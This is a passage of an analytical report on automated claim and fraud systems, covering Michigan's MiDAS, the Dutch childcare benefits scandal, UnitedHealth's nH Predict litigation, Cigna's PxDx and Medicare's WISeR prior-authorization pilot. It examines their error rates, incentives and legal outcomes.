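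Michigan could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the disputed sum, so an alleged overpayment of $3,000 could become a debt of $15,000 before interest. The state could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The state's auditor found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. The agency had also failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

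The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, covers less than half of its fraud findings. The system flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. Under pressure from federal officials, the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Nothing suggests that the re-examined cases were a random sample. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Congressman Sander Levin immediately asked the state to examine the rest.

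Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The rate in the first batch, 93%, may have been higher because it contained more findings that no employee had looked at. If the 47.5% rate held for all 28,000, about 68% of the findings re-examined in both batches were wrong. That would still be appalling, but applying 93% to all 53,633 cases overstates the number of false findings by thousands.

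The state auditor found that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. This is close to the first review's result, but it is weak evidence about the people who never appealed, and the later review suggests that many of their cases were stronger.

Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing its fraud determinations in August 2017 and began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The refunds did not compensate people for the bankruptcies and lost homes that some blamed on the false accusations.

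The main lawsuit over that harm, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and spent years on preliminary questions. A lower court ruled that the workers had sued too late. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that the time limit for suing began when the state took their money, not when it sent the notices. In 2022, the same court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The $20 million settlement followed that October and averaged less than $2,500 for each of the more than 8,000 people who shared it.

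Michigan later made the opposite error. During the pandemic, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay a surge in claims faster, and a later audit called for more human intervention, according to Bridge Michigan. As of December 2023, the agency was still planning to replace the system (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues*, 2023).

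### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays an allowance toward childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving the allowance when the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it. For years the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. Software, law and the behavior of officials each contributed to the scandal in different ways, though accounts of it often blame an algorithm.

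Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the software as a "risk classification model" that gave applications a statistical score for how likely they were to contain errors. The tax office used the scores to decide which parents a civil servant should check, so the model was used for triage and people made the decisions.

The office also treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. It should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called this unlawful and discriminatory and imposed a €2.75 million fine in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). A second fine, of €3.7 million, was for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters that extended well beyond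 childcare, according to DutchNews (2022).

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analyzed all applications from 2014 and 2018, and NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to be selected for checks. Households with incomes under €20,000 received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores from the tax office's model, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. The tax office stopped using the model after a critical report by the consultancy KPMG. Auditors have also looked for similar bias in other European scoring systems.

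A high score led to a check, and the recovery rules determined how much a parent who failed it had to repay. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers €9,000, and the parent must pay the other €1,000. She can prove only €900 of her share. Under a proportionate rule, the allowance would cover 90% of the €9,900 she can account for, so she would repay €90. The tax office instead held that a parent who could not prove the full cost had no right to any allowance, so it would demand the whole €9,000.

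The courts supported this reading for years, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld decisions against the parents until 2019. The head of the data protection authority later called those rulings unprecedented in their seriousness, according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

Officials added a third layer. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five signs that they had treated a parent with bias:

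- they stopped her allowance without looking at her individual case
- they demanded too wide a range of documents
- they put her through a "zero tolerance" investigation
- they noticed that something was missing but did not ask her for it
- they refused or cut the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

None of these errors requires an algorithm. Officials also wrongly accused some people of "intent or gross negligence" over other benefits and then refused them a repayment plan.

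A hypothetical example separates the effect of the biased score from that of the recovery rule. Suppose the score selects 400 parents of foreign descent and 200 of Dutch descent from two groups of equal size, and half of those selected lack proof of some small payment. If each of those 300 parents must repay €9,000, the tax office demands €2.7 million. An unbiased score would select 300 from each group, which would distribute the demands more fairly, but the total would still be €2.7 million. With the biased score and the proportionate rule, the office would demand €27,000, or 99% less.

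Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the practice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. A later parliamentary inquiry blamed many parties. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the inquiry concluded the government had acted illegally, and that politicians and the press had stirred up alarm about fraud.

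### Redress as another mass of claims

Compensating the parents created a new high-volume claims system with errors of its own. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the government had recognized 43,753 as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Recognized parents received €40,418 on average, and about 60% received exactly the €30,000 minimum. The formula pays a quarter of the sum the parent lost, plus €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted. A parent who lost €9,000 and had problems for ten years would get €12,250 by that formula, or €21,250 with the original €9,000 added, which is still below the minimum.

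The government first put each application through a quick test and later through a full assessment. The full assessment recognized 14,805 parents whom the quick test had not, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of answers to the lower house of parliament. That is about a third of all recognized victims. If the quick test had been final, these parents would have been wrongly denied a second time.

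Some parents may also have received compensation in error. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC cited seven sources close to the assessments who believed that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as eligible, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

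Part of the dispute concerns old letters to parents whose allowances the tax office stopped because they did not respond. If the office could not show that it had written to them, this could count in the parents' favor. The assessors did not use a database of sent mail that investigators have judged reliable. The responsible minister rejects NRC's account. She argues that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered, and that nobody could settle the number of errors without assessing everyone again. She refuses to reassess the parents or reclaim any money. This is reasonable toward the parents, who would otherwise face the same office's demands a second time, but it leaves the true error rate unknown.

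The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which just over €1.7 billion was this basic compensation. The rest includes payments to children, help with debts and the cost of running the scheme. Parents can also claim for further losses, and more than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month in September, and that the minister said it needed to reach at least 675 to meet her end-of-2027 target.

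New liabilities are still appearing. By the end of 2025, the government had paid 115,368 children up to €10,000 each. According to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent in a judgment published on November 25, 2026.

### Proof, notices and appeals

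All three agencies made people prove their innocence. Under Robodebt, people had to provide evidence of earnings from as long as five years before. A former café worker would need payslips from an employer that might no longer exist, although the government had calculated its own figure with a simple division. MiDAS counted an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent. Dutch parents had to document every euro of their own contribution. In scoring theory, a flag is a reason to look more closely at a claim, but in these cases it became the decision unless the accused person could refute it.

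That made the notices crucial, and many people could not use them. Some Australians could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An agency that treats silence as agreement will be most confident in its results for people like these, whom it failed to reach. The department was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable people, but it applied its own markers of vulnerability inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed.

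Appeals failed for different reasons. In Australia, people won their appeals, but the department ignored the reasoning in those decisions. In Michigan, most of those who got a ruling won, but others missed the deadline because they did not know they had been accused. Dutch parents could lose even at the highest administrative court, because it interpreted the law as the tax office did. More appeals would have helped in Michigan, but in the Netherlands they would mainly have produced more judgments against parents.

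Even a court order may not make an overwhelmed agency decide cases on time. By the end of 2025, Dutch judges had issued 17,937 orders requiring the compensation office to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. Judges can attach a daily penalty to such orders, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalties no longer worked as an incentive.

### Was the software to blame?

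Many administrators would say that these were failures of law and management, and that AI had little to do with them. Robodebt's calculation was a division, and a clerk doing it on paper would have produced the same false debts. Better software would not have helped, because an annual total does not show when the money was earned. Given only the $26,000 figure, a current language model could not work out that the shop worker had earned nothing since the middle of the year.

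A clerk would have had to open each file, and might have noticed that the person had stopped claiming when she found work. Automation removed that chance and made each new accusation almost free, but the saving was small compared with what the scheme has cost the government. If checking payslips and making a telephone call took five hours per person, checking 381,000 people would take one employee about 1,100 years and cost around A$170 million at A$150,000 a year. The scheme has cost the government 14 times as much.

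Michigan's case is the best evidence that removing people from the decision mattered. When staff reviewed the first 22,427 cases, they cleared 93% of them, so an employee with the file could usually see that the accusation was unsupported. Managers chose to treat a failure to respond as fraud, but the automated system applied that rule tens of thousands of times before anyone checked.

The objection is strongest in the Netherlands, where civil servants handled the selected cases and caused much of the harm themselves. Their involvement did not protect claimants, because they followed a harsh rule and suspected the claimants from the start. Still, the score affected which claimants were harmed. The human rights institute has issued 31 rulings on individual parents' complaints against the benefits service, finding indirect discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one.

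The administrators are therefore right about where most of the errors came from, but the software still did harm by turning one bad rule into hundreds of thousands of debts. The kind of test an agency runs also matters. A technical test would have shown that Robodebt's software divided by 26 correctly. A random check of 50 debts against payslips would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one false debt, even if only one debt in ten was false.

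### What inquiries reveal and miss

An inquiry can obtain evidence that claimants, journalists and most auditors never see. Holmes's commission received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An appeal could show that one debt was false, but only the internal papers and testimony could show that lawyers had warned against averaging before the scheme began and that the Cabinet had received a misleading proposal.

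An inquiry can also use this evidence to assign responsibility, though consequences may be slow. Holmes put her referrals of individuals for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter. According to the socialist news site WSWS (2026), the chapter became public three years later and named five officials and Scott Morrison, the minister who had proposed the scheme. A referral asks another body to investigate and is not a finding of guilt.

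Inquiries are much worse at showing how common such failures are. Governments order them after disasters, usually once victims, lawyers and reporters have uncovered much of what went wrong. If a faulty rule cost 10,000 families €15 a month, they would lose €1.8 million a year between them, but probably no one would hold a public hearing about it. We therefore can't tell from three famous cases whether mass errors are rare, or routine but usually too small to notice.

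The same selection makes it hard to identify causes by comparing the cases. All three agencies sent notices that many people could not use, but agencies whose systems work tolerably well may send equally bad ones. Finding out whether poor notices make a disaster more likely would require examining ordinary systems too, but governments do not appoint royal commissions to study benefit offices that draw no complaints.

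## Court filings and government records on algorithms in health coverage

Most of what the public knows about the software that American health insurers use to review claims comes from lawsuits, including one that forced the federal government to release records. No royal commission has examined this software. Lawsuits can produce evidence while a system is still running, years before an inquiry would report. But a complaint contains allegations, and the insurer's reply is also one side's account. A genuine internal document can show what managers wanted without establishing what happened to patients. No court has yet decided whether the software in these cases caused wrongful denials.

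Most of the disputes concern Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The government pays for treatment directly in traditional Medicare, while in Medicare Advantage a private insurer provides the benefits under a government contract. Private insurers rely heavily on prior authorization, deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment. They made nearly 50 million such decisions for Medicare Advantage members in 2023, while traditional Medicare made fewer than 400,000, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry.

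### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

After leaving the hospital, an elderly patient may spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists help her recover. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, reviews this care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and for other insurers. Its statistical tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million earlier patients in its database to estimate how many days she will stay. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool also estimates how much function she will regain and how intensive her therapy will be, and shows where similar patients went afterwards.

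Such an estimate describes what happened to similar patients, which may differ from what this patient needs. Suppose 100 similar patients stayed 17 days on average, but 20 of them needed 30 days. Seventeen days is then a good estimate for the next patient, but if the insurer stops paying on day 17, one patient in five loses 13 days of care that she needs. The estimate will also be too low if some earlier patients went home early because an insurer had stopped paying. Wisconsin's model for unemployment claims could reproduce past mistakes in the same way.

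Patients and their families sued the company in a Minnesota federal court in late 2023. In that case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, they allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgment. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says that UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, until the algorithm determined that it was done, and that they then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover his care after the denial and that appeals were made on his behalf, but it denies any liability.

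The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict also comes from the complaint, which alleges that 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

The strongest evidence against the company so far comes from internal documents that the news site STAT reported on. According to the documents, naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days that the software projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to a coordinator's whole caseload, and her patients' projected stays totaled 1,000 days, she had a margin of ten days for all of them, which a single patient staying two extra weeks would have exceeded.

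A target like this also makes the software look accurate, because when staff end coverage close to the predicted day, most patients leave around then. A close match between predicted and actual stays would therefore be poor evidence that nH Predict forecasts well.

### UnitedHealth's account of who decides

UnitedHealth says that the nH Predict software is never used to deny care. In the process it describes, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether a stay is still medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023 but still use it to plan discharges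 and to help set the dates on which they check whether a patient still qualifies.

Even if this account is true, nH Predict could still affect who loses coverage. Suppose a patient needs 24 days of care, but her file has so little detail that any physician who reads it after day 14 will wrongly conclude that she can go home. She loses eight days if the software's estimate leads the coordinator to schedule a review on day 16, but only one if the review is on day 23. The physician makes the same mistake in both cases and may never have seen the estimate. A coordinator with a 1% target would also have a reason to refer patients who were about to exceed their projected stay.

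In this role, nH Predict is a triage tool, and it could influence what happens to a claim without denying it. Measuring that influence would require the records of individual cases, to compare whether patients with shorter estimates faced earlier reviews and more refusals than equally sick patients with longer ones.

### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Lokken* because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith. The company had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court will ask whether it kept that promise. Either side could therefore win based on who made the decisions, regardless of whether the decisions were medically correct.

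The case has already forced the company to disclose a good deal. By February 2026 it had produced nearly 55,000 pages, and the following month a magistrate judge ordered more in US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). UnitedHealth must hand over documents on

- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- the savings on post-acute care that the company expected from buying naviHealth
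- the pay, evaluation and discipline of coordinators and medical directors
- the work of its internal AI Review Board.

The judge did not require UnitedHealth to hand over nH Predict's data, rules or source code, which she considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may learn what managers wanted from the software and what they told their staff, but they lack the material to test its predictions directly. The judge also did not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, because that question goes to the merits of the case.

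Her order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. She cited it to explain why older documents were relevant and did not decide what caused the increase. According to UnitedHealth, naviHealth started reviewing its members' care in July 2019 and brought nH Predict with it, so comparing denial rates before and after that date cannot separate the contractor's effect from the software's.

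The UnitedHealth case is not close to trial. In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set December 2027 as the date for trial readiness. Those dates may change, because on September 1 the court asked both sides to propose further extensions. It also let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The amendment concerned the filed-rate defense, which broadly holds that courts should not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected that the request came over a year late (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for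 Leave*, 2026).

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar suit in Kentucky over the same tool. The plaintiffs in *Barrows v. Humana* allege that the company knew nH Predict was "highly inaccurate" and counted on few members appealing, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. Humana has said publicly, much as UnitedHealth has, that a person stays involved whenever it uses AI and that only physicians deny coverage.

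The Kentucky case is broader than the one in Minnesota. In August 2025, a judge let the plaintiffs pursue fraud and unjust enrichment as well as breach of contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The theory is that Humana should have told members about the software. If the claim succeeds, concealing the use of an algorithm could be costly even where the algorithm's results were correct. The parties were still exchanging documents in May 2026, and in July they jointly asked for a new timetable, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026). The plaintiffs had not yet filed for class certification at that point.

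### Cigna's PxDx

The insurer Cigna uses a much simpler system, PxDx. A medical bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis, and PxDx checks whether Cigna's rules allow the combination. If they don't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. A lawsuit in federal court in California alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

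Cigna replies that PxDx is simple sorting, not AI, and that the check cannot keep anyone from getting care because it takes place after treatment. The description is fair, since PxDx applies fixed rules, but it does not answer the allegation that doctors signed denials without reading the files. Cigna also overlooks patients who are billed for treatment they have already had.

If the rules accept a certain blood test for five diagnoses and a doctor orders it for good reason in a patient with a sixth, rarer one, PxDx will flag that combination every time. Only someone who opens the file can see that the test was justified. An insurer's doctor who signed a denial every second could not open any files, so PxDx's flag would in effect decide the claim.

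Potter reported in late September 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the case, so the allegation about review time has not been tested at trial. If Cigna kept records of how long its doctors had each file open, it could use them to refute the allegation.

### Medicare's own experiment with AI review

On January 1, 2026, traditional Medicare began requiring prior authorization for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), applies to services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot through 2031 and may add services, companies and regions.

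Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. Outsiders know little about how the software works and can't tell whether a given company relies on fixed rules, statistical scores or language models. The companies are supposed to answer within three days. CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial but does not require this for approvals.

A doctor who doesn't ask for authorization can still treat the patient, but has no assurance that Medicare will pay. If she asks and the company refuses, she can resubmit the request with better evidence, but she can appeal only after she has treated the patient and Medicare has denied the claim. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment first, and a patient who gives up after the refusal never reaches an appeal.

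### Paying reviewers from what Medicare saves

The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews. WISeR companies instead receive a percentage of the savings attributed to their work, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, calls "averted expenses". Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, explains that these savings are calculated from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5 to 10%, according to Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

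A hypothetical example illustrates the strength of the incentive. Suppose a company earns 10% of the savings and refuses 1,000 valid requests for a $1,000 treatment. Fifty of the patients get the treatment anyway and win on appeal, while the rest go without. The company earns $100 for each of the other 950, or $95,000. If CMS then applies the largest quality reduction, the company still keeps $85,500. It would have earned nothing from these requests if it had approved them all.

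In the earlier theoretical example, an agency denied claims too readily because it bore little of the harm. Here the reviewer profits from a wrongful denial unless the doctor resubmits successfully or the patient wins an appeal. A 10% reduction leaves 90% of that gain in place, so it can't reverse the incentive, but a large enough penalty for each wrongful denial found in a random sample could.

CMS has a reasonable case for checking these services. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide too many. Even Yaver (2026), a sharp critic of the pilot, sets out this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. CMS also cites an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending. These are reasons for review, but CMS could pay for careful reviews without rewarding refusals.

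### The records released in September and October 2026

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages on September 8. Two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, had denied more than it approved. Many requests were still unanswered after the promised three days, and one had waited 83 days.

The same records show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. It called this "the only path available" because CMS had refused to postpone the start. Any errors from such a policy would be wrongful approvals rather than wrongful denials, despite the financial incentive to deny. A low denial rate in Ohio in those months would therefore be weak evidence of the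 quality of its requests or the accuracy of the review.

Even so, doctors in Ohio complained of long waits. In responses to a feedback form in March, one reported cases that had been pending for over a month and a half, and another described patients crying in pain at the bedside, EFF reports. Because responding was voluntary, the complaints can't establish how common such delays were, but they do show that a claimant can suffer from a faulty system even when it is supposed to approve everything.

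In October, EFF published over 800 more pages, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced. They include letters from January to March in which CMS confronted four of the six companies:

| Company and state | What CMS objected to | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some 23 days old | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
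| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | It had joined about a month late, and the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | A request portal that missed its extended opening date | None in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. EFF reports that Virtix had to submit a plan too. Zyter said its work had met the program's deadlines as of February 28.

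Zyter's distinction between technical faults and clinical review may be accurate, but it matters less to patients than to the company. If a clinician decides correctly but nobody sends the letter, the patient's doctor doesn't know whether to go ahead or what evidence to add. During those weeks, the effect is the same as a denial, though the company may record a correct and timely approval in its statistics.

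The letters are better evidence than an advocacy group's summary because CMS wrote them about its own contractors and had reason to want its pilot to succeed. To its credit, CMS noticed these failures within weeks, while Michigan officials took years to re-examine the accusations from MiDAS. But CMS could easily spot missing letters because it only had to check dates. To find out whether Virtix was refusing the right requests, clinicians would have had to read the files, and the agency's phrase about patterns that "raise questions" suggests that it did not yet know.

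CMS says that clinician review, lost payments and quality scores protect patients. It had not answered Newsweek's questions about the letters when Hanson's article appeared in November.

### Treatments that nobody refused

Denial counts also miss the people who never complete a request. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle rancher in rural Oklahoma who used to drive two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. Under WISeR, he made the trip twice to get one injection, and his clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt. He told Tahir he hasn't gone. If he never returns, Medicare saves money without issuing a denial.

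Researchers measured the combined effect of refusals, delays and discouragement by comparing health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in those states received 15% fewer spinal injections than expected, and use of the other targeted services studied was nearly 20% lower, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The comparison makes it unlikely that a national trend explains the drop.

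The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Delays could explain some of this, since an injection postponed from March to April is counted in the second quarter instead of the first. Doctors may also have learned which documents the companies wanted. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, thinks doctors are adapting quickly and asks whether the extra paperwork will be worthwhile if it ultimately changes little about who gets care.

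The drop could mean that WISeR is working. If most of the missing injections wouldn't have helped, patients avoided a needless procedure and Medicare saved money, but if most were necessary, thousands of people may have stayed in pain. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, calls this the key question and says it can't yet be answered from the data. The study measures the whole program, so it doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring prior authorization, which might have reduced treatment just as much if it were done by fax.

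### WISeR in Congress

According to Hanson, the Government Accountability Office found in May 2026 that WISeR's founding document in effect gives the companies the power to decide some Medicare claims. CMS should therefore have sent the document to Congress before launching the pilot. Unlike the claims in the lawsuits, this is an official finding, but it concerns the companies' power and CMS's procedure, not how often the companies are wrong.

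Opposition in Congress has not stopped the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding. In *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026), Olsen linked this step to complaints about delayed care. Later that month, Democrats wrote to CMS asking for more data (Olsen, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). In July, an attempt to take up a repeal failed in the Senate, 46 to 50, along party lines (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

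The House spending bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the WISeR pilot running. The pilot was still operating in early December. The temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to add a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

### Surveys, denial counts and the missing data

People often cite surveys as evidence that AI is increasing denials. The American Medical Association polled 1,000 physicians in December 2024, and 61% worried that insurers' use of AI was increasing prior authorization denials. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, reported in 2025 that 84% of the health insurers it surveyed used AI or machine learning.

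The first figure measures what doctors believe. A doctor sees the refusal but usually not the software behind it, and may blame AI for a decision a nurse made from a checklist. The second measures adoption, so an insurer that uses a model only to approve easy requests counts the same as one that uses it to find reasons for refusing. Together, the two figures are not evidence that one caused the other.

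In April 2026, the Washington State Hospital Association asked 16 hospitals about WISeR, according to Hanson. The hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, whereas they used to complete the whole procedure in about two. The sample is small and hospitals have an interest in the answer, but they observe directly when they send a request and when the reply comes, which can make their answers more informative.

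The number of denials does not show how many were wrong. Suppose one company receives 1,000 requests and refuses only the 600 that break the rules, while another receives 1,000 valid requests and refuses 100 of them. The first company issued six times as many denials, but only the second made errors. The 20,000 WISeR denials could resemble either case. Some may also be refusals for missing documents that the companies reversed when the doctor sent them.

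CMS could estimate how many of those denials were wrong by drawing 400 at random and having independent clinicians decide them again without seeing the original result. If half were found wrong, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. At half an hour per file, the work would take 200 hours. The clinicians would also need to review a sample of approvals, because a company could otherwise improve its score by approving everything, as Innovaccer planned to do.

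This would give the error rate of the whole process, including human review. To isolate the software's contribution, an investigator would need a log of what it recommended in each case, what the clinician saw, how long she spent and what she decided. A company could also hide the recommendation from reviewers in a randomly chosen half of cases and compare the results. For nH Predict, it could set review dates without the tool for a random group of patients, then compare how often they lost coverage or returned to the hospital with the rates for patients whose dates were set with the tool.

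## What appeal statistics show about errors

Appeals can provide evidence of errors that a count of denials can't, because someone looks at the claim again. But appeal results can be badly misleading unless the reader knows how many people appealed, who they were and why the decision changed.

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published appeal figures for skilled nursing facility care, the kind of care at issue in the nH Predict lawsuits. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers admission requests that 19 Medicare Advantage organizations processed in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies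 Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports about 109,400 requests, 13,500 denials, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth received 42% of all the appeals, or about 1,030, and overturned the denial in 99.7% of them, so roughly three failed. The article attributes the overall result mostly to UnitedHealth, but based on the counts, the other 18 insurers together still overturned about 91%.

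The naviHealth figures don't measure the accuracy of the company's AI. The inspector general's data show who processed a request, but not whether software scored it or what a clinician saw on the screen. UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization more than a year before these requests. If so, the tool did not influence UnitedHealth's decisions in the sample. The best-known allegations in the lawsuits also concern insurers that stopped paying partway through a stay, whereas these denials kept patients from being admitted.

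The number of nursing home residents making requests probably doesn't fully explain naviHealth's higher denial rate. Insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else, so a contractor with many nursing home residents would deny a larger share overall. But naviHealth's denial rate for those residents alone was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers, according to a letter to UnitedHealthcare from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Stricter criteria, worse training or software could each produce such a gap. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare which predictive tools it uses and how it keeps them from unduly influencing clinicians.

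### From appealed denials to all denials

Patients did not appeal 82% of the nursing denials, and nobody knows how those appeals would have ended. The figures do set limits on the answer. Let a be the appeal rate and o the overturn rate. The share of all denials that patients appealed and insurers overturned is a × o. If none of the other denials would have been overturned, that is the total. If all of them would have been, the total also includes the unappealed share, 1 − a. The share of denials that would fall if everyone appealed therefore lies between

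ao and ao + (1 − a) = 1 − a(1 − o).

With a = 0.18 and o = 0.95, the limits are 17.1% and 99.1%. They always differ by 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher overturn rate raises both limits without narrowing the gap.

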